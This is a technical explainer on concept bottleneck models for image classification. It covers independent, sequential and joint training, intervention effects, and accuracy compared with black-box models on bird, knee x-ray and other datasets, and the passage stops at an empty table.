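The new method beats machine labels everywhere and comes fairly close to full labelling. With embeddings from another image model, DINOv3, it overtakes the fully labelled model on CUB, by 0.89 to 0.86. This is probably because DINOv3 is a stronger image model, since having fewer labels can't be a benefit. A fairer comparison on CUB keeps CLIP's embeddings and fits a linear probe to them with all the labels. The probe's concept score was only about three points higher than the new method's, even though the new method had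 just 7% of the labels.

CUB may overstate this method's performance as well. If every bird of a species has the same labels, then one labelled photograph gives the correct labels for all the others, and the method only has to place birds of the same species near each other. The skin lesions are a better test of whether a few expert labels are worth paying for, because each image has its own diagnosis and general-purpose vision models have learned little about skin lesions. The models with machine-made labels had areas under the ROC curve between 0.50 and 0.57 for lesion type, hardly better than guessing. With 340 expert-labelled images, the new method reached 0.88 using CLIP and 0.92 using DINOv3, compared with 0.91 for the standard model trained on all 7,000.

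## How is a concept bottleneck model trained?

Once every training example has concept labels, a developer must choose what to train the label predictor f on. It can learn from the concept labels, which are what a person would enter when correcting the model, or from the concept predictor's estimates, which are what it will receive the rest of the time. Koh and colleagues compared these two options with a third, which trains the concept predictor and label predictor together.

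### From an ordinary network to a bottleneck

A developer makes a bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k units and adding a concept loss, which penalizes each unit for differing from its concept label. The network up to and including that layer becomes the concept predictor g, and the rest becomes f.

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues retrained the last 12 convolutional layers of their ResNet-18 and added a layer that outputs the ten concept scores. The label predictor has two layers of 50 units and a single output, with about 3,150 adjustable weights in total. The concept loss is the squared difference between each concept's score and its label. The researchers first rescaled the labels to a common spread, so that no finding would count for more just because radiologists graded it on a wider scale.

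For the birds, the researchers retrained the whole of Inception-v3, a larger image-recognition network, and used a single linear layer as the label predictor. The bird concepts are yes-or-no, so the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct value. If a wing is black, a predicted probability of 0.8 for "black" gives a loss of 0.22, and one of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The researchers weighted errors on present concepts more heavily so that the model would not learn to predict "absent" nearly every time.

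### The training objectives

Write L_Y for the loss on the answer and L_C for the concept loss, added up over all k concepts. Each method minimises a sum over the training examples:

| Method | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g held fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |
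| Black-box baseline | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum, at the same time |

Independent training fits f to the true concepts, although f will receive g's predictions once the model is in use. f's objective doesn't use images, so a developer could fit f to records that have no x-ray. On CUB with class-level labels, f has very little variety to learn from, because there are at most 200 different inputs, one for each species.

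Sequential training fits g first, runs it on the training images, and then fits f on the resulting scores. This lets f compensate for g's errors, for example by giving more weight to joint space narrowing if the spur scores are unreliable. Kumar and colleagues trained their face-matching system this way, as did De Fauw and colleagues with their retina system.

Joint training adjusts f and g at the same time. An error in the answer changes f and also passes back through f into g, so the concept scores shift towards whatever helps predict the answer. The concept loss pulls them back towards the concept labels.

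These names are not quite standard. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses "independent" for a model whose label layer learns directly from the original image features. Such a model has no bottleneck between image and answer, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of Koh and colleagues' independent models.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one concept, whose true value is 0 or 1, and the answer is always twice that value. The concept predictor outputs 0.2 when the concept is absent and 0.8 when it is present. Let f be a straight line.

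Independent training fits f to the true values, so f has to map 0 to 0 and 1 to 2, which gives f(c) = 2c. Sequential training fits f to the predicted values, so f has to map 0.2 to 0 and 0.8 to 2, which gives f(c) = 3.33c − 0.67. The table shows each model's output before and after a person replaces the predicted score with the true value. The bottom row adds a new image for which g's score is far from the true value.

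| True concept | Score from g | Correct answer | Independent: before → after | Sequential: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 → 0 | 0 → −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 → 2 | 2 → 2.67 |
| 1 | 0.2 (misread) | 2 | 0.4 → 2 | 0 → 2.67 |

On images where g makes its usual predictions, correcting the concepts reduces the independent model's error from 0.4 to zero but raises the sequential model's error from zero to 0.67. Koh and colleagues explain the trade-off in their own results in the same way, saying that each label predictor does best on the kind of input it was trained on and that true concepts have a different distribution from predicted ones. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), the independent models also generally responded best to corrections, and the researchers give much the same reason.

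Corrections can still help a sequential model when they fix a real mistake, as with the misread image, where the error falls from 2 to 0.67. They do harm when they overwrite scores that f already maps to the right answer. Someone who knew how g behaves could avoid this by entering 0.8 for "present", since f has learned to map 0.8 to an answer of 2.

The example favours sequential training in one respect, because a score of 0.2 nearly always means "absent" and f can fully correct for g's uncertainty. In a real model, the score for a present concept varies from image to image, so f can only correct for the average pattern.

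### Choosing the weight λ

In joint training, λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the loss on the answer. As λ approaches 0, the concept loss stops affecting training and the model becomes the black-box baseline. In the example above, g could then output 5 for "absent" and 9 for "present", and f would learn 0.5c − 2.5 and be right every time. A user who entered 1 for "present" would get an answer of −2 instead of 2.

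As λ approaches infinity, joint training approaches sequential training, in which the concept loss alone determines g, and f fits the scores g produces. Joint training therefore covers a range of models between the black box and the sequential bottleneck. Independent training is outside this range because it never trains f on g's output.

Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the highest task accuracy among models whose concept accuracy stayed high on validation data. They chose λ = 1 for OAI and λ = 0.01 for CUB. Because λ multiplies each concept's loss separately, and CUB has 112 concepts to OAI's ten, the total weight on concepts is 10 for OAI and about 1.1 for CUB. That is a ninefold difference, compared with a hundredfold difference in λ.

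This comparison is still rough because the two tasks' losses are in different units. A bird model that guesses evenly among 200 species has a label loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. If it also gives every concept a 50% probability, its weighted concept loss is 0.01 × 112 × ln 2, or about 0.8, ignoring the extra weight on rare concepts. At the start of training, the label loss is therefore several times as large as the weighted loss for all the concepts together.

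A value of λ that works on one dataset may fail on another. With λ = 0.01 on the knee data, the scores matched the true concepts less well, and correcting them no longer helped. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that, on a small artificial task, the scores carry more information absent from the concept labels with λ = 0.01 than with λ = 1. Shin and colleagues reused 0.01 for CUB but used 0.1 for their synthetic data. On photographs of skin disease, they tried four values from 0.01 to 5, and none produced a joint model that improved when they corrected its concepts.

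Papers also differ in which loss λ multiplies. *Tree of Concepts* (2026), which applies bottleneck models to clinical data that change over time, puts λ on the label loss, so a large λ favours the answer over the concepts. This is the reverse of Koh and colleagues' convention.

### Logits, probabilities and yes-or-no scores

The knee model's concept scores are ordinary numbers that g passes straight to f. In classification, g first computes a logit for each concept, which is a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts the logit ℓ into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.953 and 6 becomes 0.998. The model can pass either the logit or the probability to f.

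Koh and colleagues gave f the logits in their main sequential and joint models for CUB. The independent f learns from zeros and ones rather than logits. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) used probabilities throughout, giving them to the joint f during training and to the independent f only at test time.

Logits make the answer easier to learn. Raising a concept's logit from 3 to 6 doubles the input to f if f receives logits, but adds only 0.045 if it receives probabilities. The same compression weakens the training signal in a joint model. As the error signal passes from the answer back to g, it is multiplied by the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.0025 at a logit of 6. Koh and colleagues suspected that this compression made optimisation harder, since their joint bird model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%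 when they used probabilities instead of logits.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports a similar effect on a synthetic task, where squashing the concept scores to between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, even though the concepts and data stayed the same. The paper therefore warns against using task accuracy to measure how well a set of concepts suits a task. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from a missing concept may come from a poor choice of input to f.

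Probabilities are much easier to correct than logits. A user who sees a black wing can set its probability to 1, but the matching logit would be infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore marked a concept as present by setting its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data, and as absent by using the 5th percentile. This resembles entering 0.8 in the worked example, because it gives f a value like those it received in training.

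Koh and colleagues call the procedure ad hoc, and it looks especially doubtful for rare concepts. Some of the 112 concepts belong to only about 10 of the 200 species, or 5% of the photographs. For these, the 95th percentile falls roughly at the boundary between birds without the concept and birds with it, so entering "present" may give f a borderline score. They found that corrections worked better in the joint model that used probabilities, although it was less accurate before any corrections.

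A developer can also round each probability to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In the worked example, this removes the trade-off because 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1, so the independent model is exact with or without corrections. But if g gives a present concept 0.45, rounding produces an answer of 0, where the soft score would have given 0.9. Rounding also discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, which may help predict the answer. In *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for these models, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) report that models with hard scores leak less than those with soft scores but are often less accurate and harder to optimise.

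Shin and colleagues also tested a compromise from Havasi and colleagues' work on leakage. It treats each soft score as a probability, draws several random lists of yes-or-no values (five per image in Shin and colleagues' tests), and averages f's predictions from them. Like rounding, this method started with a higher task error than soft scores, but the gap closed quickly when the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first.

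### What recent models use

Recent papers use different training methods, largely because they use the concepts for different purposes. Those that use joint training usually do so for accuracy. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tried all three methods on images of industrial products and chose joint training because it was slightly better than independent training at distinguishing defective items from normal ones. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also uses joint training, with λ weighting the concept loss as in the original formulation.

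Others use sequential training to stop the answer from influencing the concepts. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, regard it as a compromise. They argue that joint training lets concepts drift from their intended meanings, while independent training gives f one kind of input in training and another in use. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of images on which a classifier fails, combines sequential training with yes-or-no scores to limit leakage.

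Zhang and colleagues are only partly right that sequential training has no mismatch between training and testing. As the worked example shows, a mismatch returns as soon as someone corrects a concept. A mismatch can also occur without corrections, because f learns from g's scores for the images g was trained on, which are usually closer to the labels than its scores for new images. A developer could reduce this second mismatch by fitting f to g's predictions for images held out from g's training.

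*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, June 2026) compared joint and sequential training on CUB, using probabilities as the input to f. The sequential model was about 12 points less accurate on the task, but its concept probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the concepts were actually present. Ramachandram recommends joint training when accuracy matters most, and sequential training when the concept scores have to reflect the attributes they name.

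Some of that accuracy gap might come from the joint model's extra training. Both models began with ten rounds of training on the concepts, but the joint model's concept predictor then trained for another 90 rounds while the sequential model's stayed fixed. However, the sequential model already ranked images by their concepts slightly better than the joint one, so a poorly trained concept predictor is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

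Joint training can also protect the concepts in ways other than adjusting λ. In the joint stage of that study, Ramachandram updated the concept predictor in steps ten times smaller than those for the label predictor, so that learning to name the species would not overwrite what the concept predictor had learned about attributes. *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses from brain scans how a tumour is responding to treatment, trains its image encoder jointly with the rest of the network and freezes it from epoch 50.

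Independent training is less common in these papers, but it suits models that users control mainly through the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses it because the layers after the bottleneck then learn only from true concept values and cannot depend on extra information in the predicted ones. Users of such a model set the desired properties directly, so these layers receive inputs similar to those they were trained on.

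### Training for corrections

A newer approach is to show f both kinds of input. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a third term to the joint objective:

L = −log p(y | x) + λ(−log p(c | x)) + α(−log p(y | c)).

The first two terms are the usual losses on the answer and the concepts. The third, with weight α, trains the label predictor directly on concept vectors. The paper's reason is that the label predictor receives the true concept vector after a user has corrected every concept.

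In the worked example, f would now have to map both 0 and 0.2 to an answer of 0, and both 0.8 and 1 to an answer of 2. The straight line that best fits all four points is f(c) = 2.35c − 0.18. Its error is 0.29 before a correction and 0.18 after one, a compromise between the independent and sequential models. A curved f could fit all four points exactly, so some of the trade-off comes from using a straight line. But ordinary sequential training would not teach a curved f to do this, because the training inputs would never include 0 or 1.

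*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows that this kind of training can teach a network concepts even without a concept loss. It describes a bird-identification network whose training penalised wrong answers after the true values of 22 concepts had replaced the outputs of selected units. The network learned to respond to such corrections, and the units came to predict their concepts fairly well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

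Users rarely correct every concept, so f usually receives a mixture of true and predicted values, which none of the original three methods trains it on. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied models with a side channel in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They found that training for the fully corrected case did not reliably prevent harm when only some concepts were corrected. They then added a penalty for any rise in the task loss as true values replace predicted ones step by step, which substantially reduced how often partial corrections did harm and how much harm they did.

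## Does a concept bottleneck model match a black box in accuracy?

Koh and colleagues found that their bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the black box on knee x-rays but less accurate on bird photographs, where the size of the gap depended on the training method. Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed, partly because researchers use different concept lists and different backbones (the image-recognition networks they build their models on).

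### The original results

Koh and colleagues graded knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3 and measured the model's root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded grades in the test set. If a model misses four grades by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, its average miss is 0.35, but its RMSE is 0.44 because squaring gives the largest miss more weight.

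For the birds, the error rate is the share of the 5,794 test photographs for which the model named the wrong species, so a rate of 0.175 means it was wrong about 17.5% of the time. Random guessing among the 200 species would be wrong 99.5% of the time.

| Model | Knees: RMSE | Birds: error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
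| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| Black box | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |
| Black box without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 0.173 ± 0.003 |
| Multitask network | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.002 |

The ± figures are two standard deviations across training runs with different random seeds. They measure variation from randomness in training, but not from the choice of test images. The bird test set has 5,794 photographs, so each error rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point from that choice. The joint model's 2.4-point deficit is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of test images.

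The knee result is harder to judge this way because the 11,320 test x-rays come from only 1,295 people. X-rays of the same person tend to be alike, so the test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### Is "competitive" a fair description?

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models' accuracy as "competitive" with that of standard models. They don't say how large a gap would still count as competitive, so readers have to check the claim against the numbers.

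On the knee-grading task, the concept bottleneck models matched or slightly beat the black box. The sequential and joint models had an RMSE about 5% lower than the black box's, a difference well outside the spread between training runs. The independent model's advantage was much smaller than the spread between its own runs, so it is better described as a tie. All these differences are tiny in practice. The best bottleneck models improved on the black box by 0.023 of a grade, while expert readers often disagree by a whole grade.

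On the bird dataset, the joint model made about 14% more errors than the black box (roughly 1,153 against 1,014), the independent model about 37% more, and the sequential model about 39% more. The gaps look smaller when expressed as accuracy, which was 82.5% for the black box, 80.1% for the joint model and 76.0% for the independent model. Both comparisons are correct, but the difference in errors matters more to someone who has to deal with the mistakes.

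Koh and colleagues say that the independent and sequential models did worse than the black box on the CUB bird dataset, and that the joint model closed most of the gap. The joint model's gap was about two thirds smaller than the sequential model's. They write that they saw no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, although they mention "some trade-off" on CUB in a plot caption. On CUB, the models with the lowest task error were black boxes and joint models that gave the concepts little weight.

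The joint model's result also depends on passing logits to the label predictor. The version that used probabilities instead made 28% more errors than the black box. Only one of the four bird bottlenecks came within three points of the black box, so "competitive" is a reasonable description of that model but generous for the other three.

The bird models became less accurate when the researchers required each unit in the narrow layer to match a named attribute. The narrowness itself was not the cause. The black box in the main comparison also has a layer of 112 units, and removing it changed the error rate only from 17.5% to 17.3%. So 112 numbers can hold the information a network needs to classify a bird, as long as what they represent isn't fixed in advance.

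### The same labels without a bottleneck

The difference in accuracy between a concept bottleneck model and a black box combines two effects. The bottleneck model is trained on concept labels that the black box isn't given, which might make it more accurate. It also has to base its answer on the concept scores alone, which might make it less accurate. If the two effects cancel out, the models will be equally accurate even though the bottleneck itself lowers accuracy.

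The multitask network learns from the same concept labels but has no bottleneck, so it helps to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the bottleneck. Comparing it with the black box gives an estimate of how much the labels improve accuracy, and comparing it with a bottleneck model gives an estimate of how much the bottleneck reduces it.

On the birds, adding the labels reduced the error rate from 17.5% to 16.2%. Imposing the bottleneck with joint training then raised it to 19.9%. The bottleneck therefore added 3.7 points of error, but the gap with the black box was only 2.4 points because the labels had removed 1.3. Compared with the multitask network, which used the labels without a bottleneck, the joint model made about 23% more errors, the independent model 48% more and the sequential model 50% more.

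On the knee data, the black box had an RMSE of 0.441. A multitask network, which was trained on the concept labels but had no bottleneck, reduced this to 0.425. The joint and sequential bottleneck models reached 0.418, so the multitask network achieved about 70% of their improvement over the black box. The remaining difference is within the multitask network's spread and may be due to chance. There is no sign that the bottleneck reduced accuracy.

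This separation is approximate, because Koh and colleagues tried several weights for the multitask network's concept loss and the labels may not help both architectures by the same amount. The comparison with the multitask network is still the more relevant one for a developer who already has concept labels, since they could use the labels to train that network instead. It would be more accurate on the bird task but would not support interventions.

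### Reading concepts out of a black box

A developer might also hope to avoid the choice by training an ordinary black box and then fitting linear probes to recover the concepts from its activations. If the probes were accurate enough, users could at least see the concepts without any loss of task accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested this approach with the same concept labels.

| Source of the concept predictions | Knees: concept RMSE | Birds: concept error |
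|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.031 ± 0.000 |
| Linear probe on the black box | 0.680 ± 0.038 | 0.093 ± 0.004 |
| Linear probe on a self-explaining network | 0.676 ± 0.026 | not tested |

The knee concepts are on a standardised scale, so a model that always predicted the average would have an RMSE of about 1. By that yardstick, the bottleneck models account for roughly 72% of the variation in the radiologists' readings and the probe for 54%. The average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the probe. (A footnote in the same paper puts it at 0.87 or more for every bottleneck model, but the lower figure fits the RMSE better.)

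On the bird data, the error rates of 3% and 9% both look low because most attributes are absent. The F1 scores, 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe, show the difference more clearly.

Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining network learns its own intermediate features, with training penalties meant to make them varied and stable enough for people to interpret. These features predicted the radiologists' concepts no better than the black box's activations did, so encouraging interpretability in general evidently did not lead the network to the particular concepts that radiologists use. Koh and colleagues could not run it on the bird dataset because it needed too much memory.

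These results show that a network trained only on grades learns a good deal about bone spurs and joint spaces, but a linear probe recovers the concepts from it less accurately than a model trained on them. The missing information may still be in the network, because a linear probe can only find what a weighted sum of activations expresses, and a more flexible probe might have found more. The researchers also searched less thoroughly on the birds, where they probed a single layer, than on the knees, where they probed the output of every block and reported the best result.

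The comparison also favours the bottleneck, because concept labels shaped many of its layers, whereas the probe could only reweight features that the network had learned for another purpose. This is a good reason for a developer with labels to use them during training, but it is weaker evidence about probes on other networks. On CUB, the linear probe that Debole and colleagues fitted to CLIP's embeddings recovered the concepts almost as well as their standard bottleneck model did. CLIP's features may have been much closer to the named attributes than those of a network trained to distinguish 200 bird species.

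### Comparisons from 2026

A fair comparison between a bottleneck model and a black box uses the same backbone for both, because the choice of backbone can affect accuracy more than the bottleneck does. In a 2026 benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, a black box built on the ResNet-50 network was 89% accurate on Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with labelled object parts. A bottleneck model that used no human concept labels, but was built on a large CLIP model, reached 96%. The difference largely reflects the CLIP backbone, so it doesn't show how a bottleneck affects accuracy.

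The table gives task accuracy in percent for fully supervised bottlenecks and black boxes with the same backbone. It also includes the 2020 bird result for reference. Soft models pass continuous scores to the label predictor, while hard models pass yes-or-no values. Each range covers three hard designs.

| Dataset and concept labels | Backbone | Soft bottleneck | Hard bottleneck | Black box | Source |
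|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 class-level | Inception-v3 | 80.1 | – | 82.5 | Koh and colleagues |
| CUB, 112 class-level | ResNet-50 | 70 | 72–73 | 73 | Alshami and colleagues |
| CUB, 112 class-level | ResNet-18 | – | 69.6 | 68.6 | Marcou and colleagues |
| CUB, 22 class-level | ResNet-18 | – | 47.9 | 64.8 | Marcou and colleagues |
| AwA2, 85 class-level | ResNet-101, frozen | – | 92.3 | 92.9 | Marcou and colleagues |
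| AwA2, 9 class-level | ResNet-101, frozen | – | 68.2 | 92.5 | Marcou and colleagues |
| PartImageNet, 40 instance-level | ResNet-50 | 71 | 9–10 | 77 | Alshami and colleagues |
| Pascal-Part, 89 instance-level | ResNet-50 | 80 | 52–70 | 89 | Alshami and colleagues |

AwA2 is a newer version of the 2009 animal dataset, with 37,322 images. PartImageNet has 24,067 photographs of 158 kinds of object, labelled with parts such as "bird wing" and "car side mirror". The version of Pascal-Part used here has 4,737 photographs of 20 kinds of object.

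Concept bottleneck models nearly match black-box models in accuracy on CUB and AwA2 when they use the full concept lists. Both datasets use class-level labels, and the concept values identify the class exactly. When Marcou and colleagues gave a linear classifier the true concept values, it was right 100% of the time. The accuracy gap is wider on both datasets with instance-level part labels, and widest where the concept list leaves out a lot.

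### How strong was the black box?

The ties on CUB are less impressive because the black boxes in those newer comparisons were only 73% and 68.6% accurate, while Koh and colleagues' black box from 2020 was 82.5% accurate. The newer bottleneck models might not tie with a black box that strong.

The backbone explains some of this difference, and the training procedure probably explains some too. Koh and colleagues used images 299 pixels wide, searched for good training settings, and retrained their final models on the training and validation images together. The newer studies used images 224 pixels wide and trained on 4,796 photographs, about a fifth fewer than Koh and colleagues used for their final models. These choices are reasonable for comparing several designs under the same conditions, but a black box trained differently could be more accurate.

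Zhang and colleagues' 2025 results can be roughly compared with those of the 2020 study because both used Inception-v3 as the backbone. Their sequential bottleneck model, with logistic regression as its label predictor, reached 76.5% on CUB, close to the 75.7% that Koh and colleagues got from sequential training. Their model was more accurate than both of the newer black boxes but still six points below the 2020 black box. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a black box, so the comparison with the 2020 one is between models from two different studies.

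Better bottleneck designs account for some of the recent progress. A standard model predicts each concept separately, even though a bird with a black crown often has a black throat too. Marcou and colleagues also tested a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which learns how the concepts vary together. It reached 71.3% on CUB, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary hard bottleneck and 68.6% for the black box. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes another way to model these dependencies, which raised a hard bottleneck's accuracy on CUB from 67.3% to 72.4%. Both designs still predict the answer only from yes-or-no concept values, so earlier models lost some of their accuracy because they predicted the concepts separately, not because of the bottleneck itself.

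None of these newer results includes a multitask network, which learns from the concept labels but doesn't have to base its prediction on them. In 2020, training on the labels this way raised accuracy on the bird dataset by 1.3 points over the black box. A bottleneck model that matches a black box today may therefore still be less accurate than a multitask network trained on the same labels.

### Where the gap persists

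On PartImageNet, the plain soft bottleneck was six points less accurate than the black box and made about 26% more errors. On Pascal-Part, it was nine points less accurate and made about 82% more errors. It was wrong on 20% of the Pascal-Part photographs, compared with 11% for the black box.

Poor concept prediction does not explain these gaps, since the plain model's concept accuracy was 99% on PartImageNet and 96% on Pascal-Part. High accuracy is easier when most parts are absent from most images, but for PartImageNet there is also direct evidence that the concept list is the problem. A classifier that Alshami and colleagues trained on the true yes-or-no part labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The 40 part names often fail to distinguish classes. For example, "quadruped head", "quadruped body" and "quadruped tail" apply to many four-legged animals.

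The hard models' 9–10% accuracy is far below the black box's 77%, but it is nearly as good as the labels allow. The soft model reaches 71%, almost 60 points more than the labels themselves seem to support. Its concept scores must give the label predictor information beyond which parts are present, so its accuracy is not good evidence that people's concepts are sufficient for the task.

Pascal-Part has more concepts than classes, but its list may not be complete, because many of its names, such as "head", "torso" and "tail", are shared by several animals. Whether the concepts separate the classes matters more than how many there are. The training set is also small, with 2,358 photographs, and some parts appear in fewer than 50 of them.

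The minimal concept bottleneck model, a newer design from the same benchmark, adds random noise to one internal number per concept during training. On Pascal-Part, it came closest to the black box in task accuracy, at 83%, but had by far the lowest concept accuracy, at 77% against 96% for the plain model. On CUB, it again had the highest task accuracy of any bottleneck model, 74%, and by far the lowest concept accuracy, 72%. Ranking the bottleneck models by task accuracy alone would put it first on both datasets and hide that it gets about a quarter of the concepts wrong.

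Marcou and colleagues found that shortening a good list of concepts lowered the hard bottleneck's accuracy. On CUB, they cut the concepts from 112 to 22, keeping seven groups such as bill shape and wing shape, and accuracy fell from 69.6% to 47.9%. On AwA2, they kept nine of the 85 attributes, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce", and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 68.2%. The black box for each test had a hidden layer sized to match the shorter list, which probably explains why it also lost almost four points on CUB, although it never used the concepts. The bottleneck with 22 CUB concepts was almost 21 points less accurate than the larger black box.

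The two losses seem to have different causes. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal attributes was right 76.2% of the time, not far above the bottleneck's 68.2%, so the short list is the main limit on accuracy. With the true values of the 22 bird attributes, the classifier was right 84.9% of the time, 37 points more than the bottleneck. Those attributes therefore still held most of the information needed to identify the species, but the model could not predict them reliably enough. With only 22 attributes, a single mistake can make one species look like another, whereas a model with 112 can make a few mistakes and still have many correct attributes that identify the bird.

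With the short concept lists, modelling how the concepts vary together added only about one point of accuracy on CUB and almost nothing on AwA2. When Marcou and colleagues added a side channel, accuracy rose to 68.2% on CUB and 91.8% on AwA2. The models then matched or nearly matched the black box, but they no longer relied on the named concepts alone.

### Instance-level labels for birds and patients

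A bottleneck model that matches a black box on CUB can fall behind when the kind of concept label changes, even if the list of concepts stays the same. Saralajew and colleagues trained joint bottleneck models with a ResNet-18 backbone on the same 112 concepts. Accuracy was 72.6% with class-level labels and 58.2% with the original labels for each photograph. They didn't train a black box, but changing the concept labels wouldn't affect one, since it doesn't use them. If a black box had reached 68.6%, as Marcou and colleagues' ResNet-18 did, the model trained on the original labels would have trailed it by about ten points. Some of that loss comes from noise in individual workers' answers, not from describing each bird as it appears.

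Training on instance-level labels need not lead to an accuracy gap, as in the knee x-ray task, though the concepts in that task largely define the grade. De Fauw and colleagues' retina system also matched an end-to-end network, but its intermediate step was a detailed tissue map.

Skin lesions may be a harder case. Zhang and colleagues used Derm7pt, which has about 2,000 images, seven clinical concepts and five diagnostic categories. With a ResNet-50 backbone, their sequential model predicted the concepts with 88.4% accuracy and the diagnosis with 66.3%. Comparing it with a black box trained on the same images would show whether the bottleneck causes the low diagnostic accuracy. The black box might do no better if the images are difficult or too few to learn from.

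Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that bottlenecks built without human labels often remain less accurate than a linear classifier fitted directly to the same backbone.

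## When do concept labels help accuracy, and when does the bottleneck cost it?

Concept labels give a model more information about each training example, which should help accuracy most when there are few examples. With a bottleneck, however, the model can use only the information in its concept scores. It loses accuracy when the concept list leaves out something useful for the prediction, and more training data doesn't fix this.

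### Fewer x-rays for the same accuracy

Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the training and validation data to see how much data the models needed. On the knee x-rays, the sequential model with about 25% of the data (about 5,300 training x-rays) did about as well as the black box with all of it (21,340).

The bottleneck model needed fewer x-rays but more labels, about 59,000 in total, because each x-ray has ten concept labels as well as a grade. If collecting and grading one x-ray costs a, and labelling its ten concepts costs b, then a quarter of the x-rays with concept labels costs less than the full set without them as long as b is less than 3a. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is likely in medicine, because a new example may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can add labels fairly cheaply.

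The training set has almost nine x-rays per person, so if the researchers drew a quarter of the individual x-rays at random, they would still cover roughly nine in ten of the people. The result therefore doesn't show that a study could recruit a quarter as many patients.

Concept labels did not reduce the need for training data as much on the bird photographs. The joint model and the black box were more accurate than the other two bottleneck models at every training set size, and the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the black box when data were scarce. The kind of label may explain the difference. A radiologist's readings describe an individual knee, so they add information that the grade doesn't contain. The bird labels are the same for every image of a species, so they show which species are alike but add nothing more about each image.

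### A linear example

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which they could calculate the advantage. The input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers with variance σ_X². Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus more noise:

c = xB + ε₁, y = cb + ε₂.

B holds the weights that produce the concepts, and b holds the weights that produce the answer. The noise has variance σ_C² in each concept and σ_Y² in the answer. To simplify the algebra, the researchers assume that the weights for different concepts are at right angles and each set of weights has length one.

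The black box fits y to x directly by least squares. The independent bottleneck model fits c to x on one set of n examples and y to c on another set of n. Even a perfect predictor would have a mean squared error of σ_C² + σ_Y², because nobody can predict the noise from x. The analysis therefore compares the models' excess error, the amount above that minimum.

The proof rests on a standard fact about least squares. Fitting p weights to n examples with noise variance s² adds an excess error of about s²p/n, because each weight picks up a little of the noise. The black box fits d weights in the presence of both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. The bottleneck model also fits d weights for each concept, but only the concept noise affects that step, at a cost of dσ_C²/n. The noise in the answer affects only its second step, which has k weights to fit and costs at most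 kσ_Y²/n. A further term, from the errors of the two steps multiplied together, shrinks faster and vanishes as n grows. Dividing one total by the other gives the limit

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of black box ≤ (kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 input numbers, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the black box's excess error. Swapping the two noise values raises the bound to (0.001 + 1)/1.1 = 0.91, which removes most of the guaranteed advantage. In this setting, concept labels help most when there are few concepts relative to the size of the input and the labels are much less noisy than the answer.

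The ratio leaves out the unavoidable error, which is the same for both models, so it can overstate the advantage. The table gives total mean squared error for the less noisy concepts, using the formulas from the proof with σ_X² = 1. The last column adds a case that Koh and colleagues did not analyse.

| Training examples | Black box | Bottleneck, complete list | Bottleneck, something missing |
|---|---|---|---|
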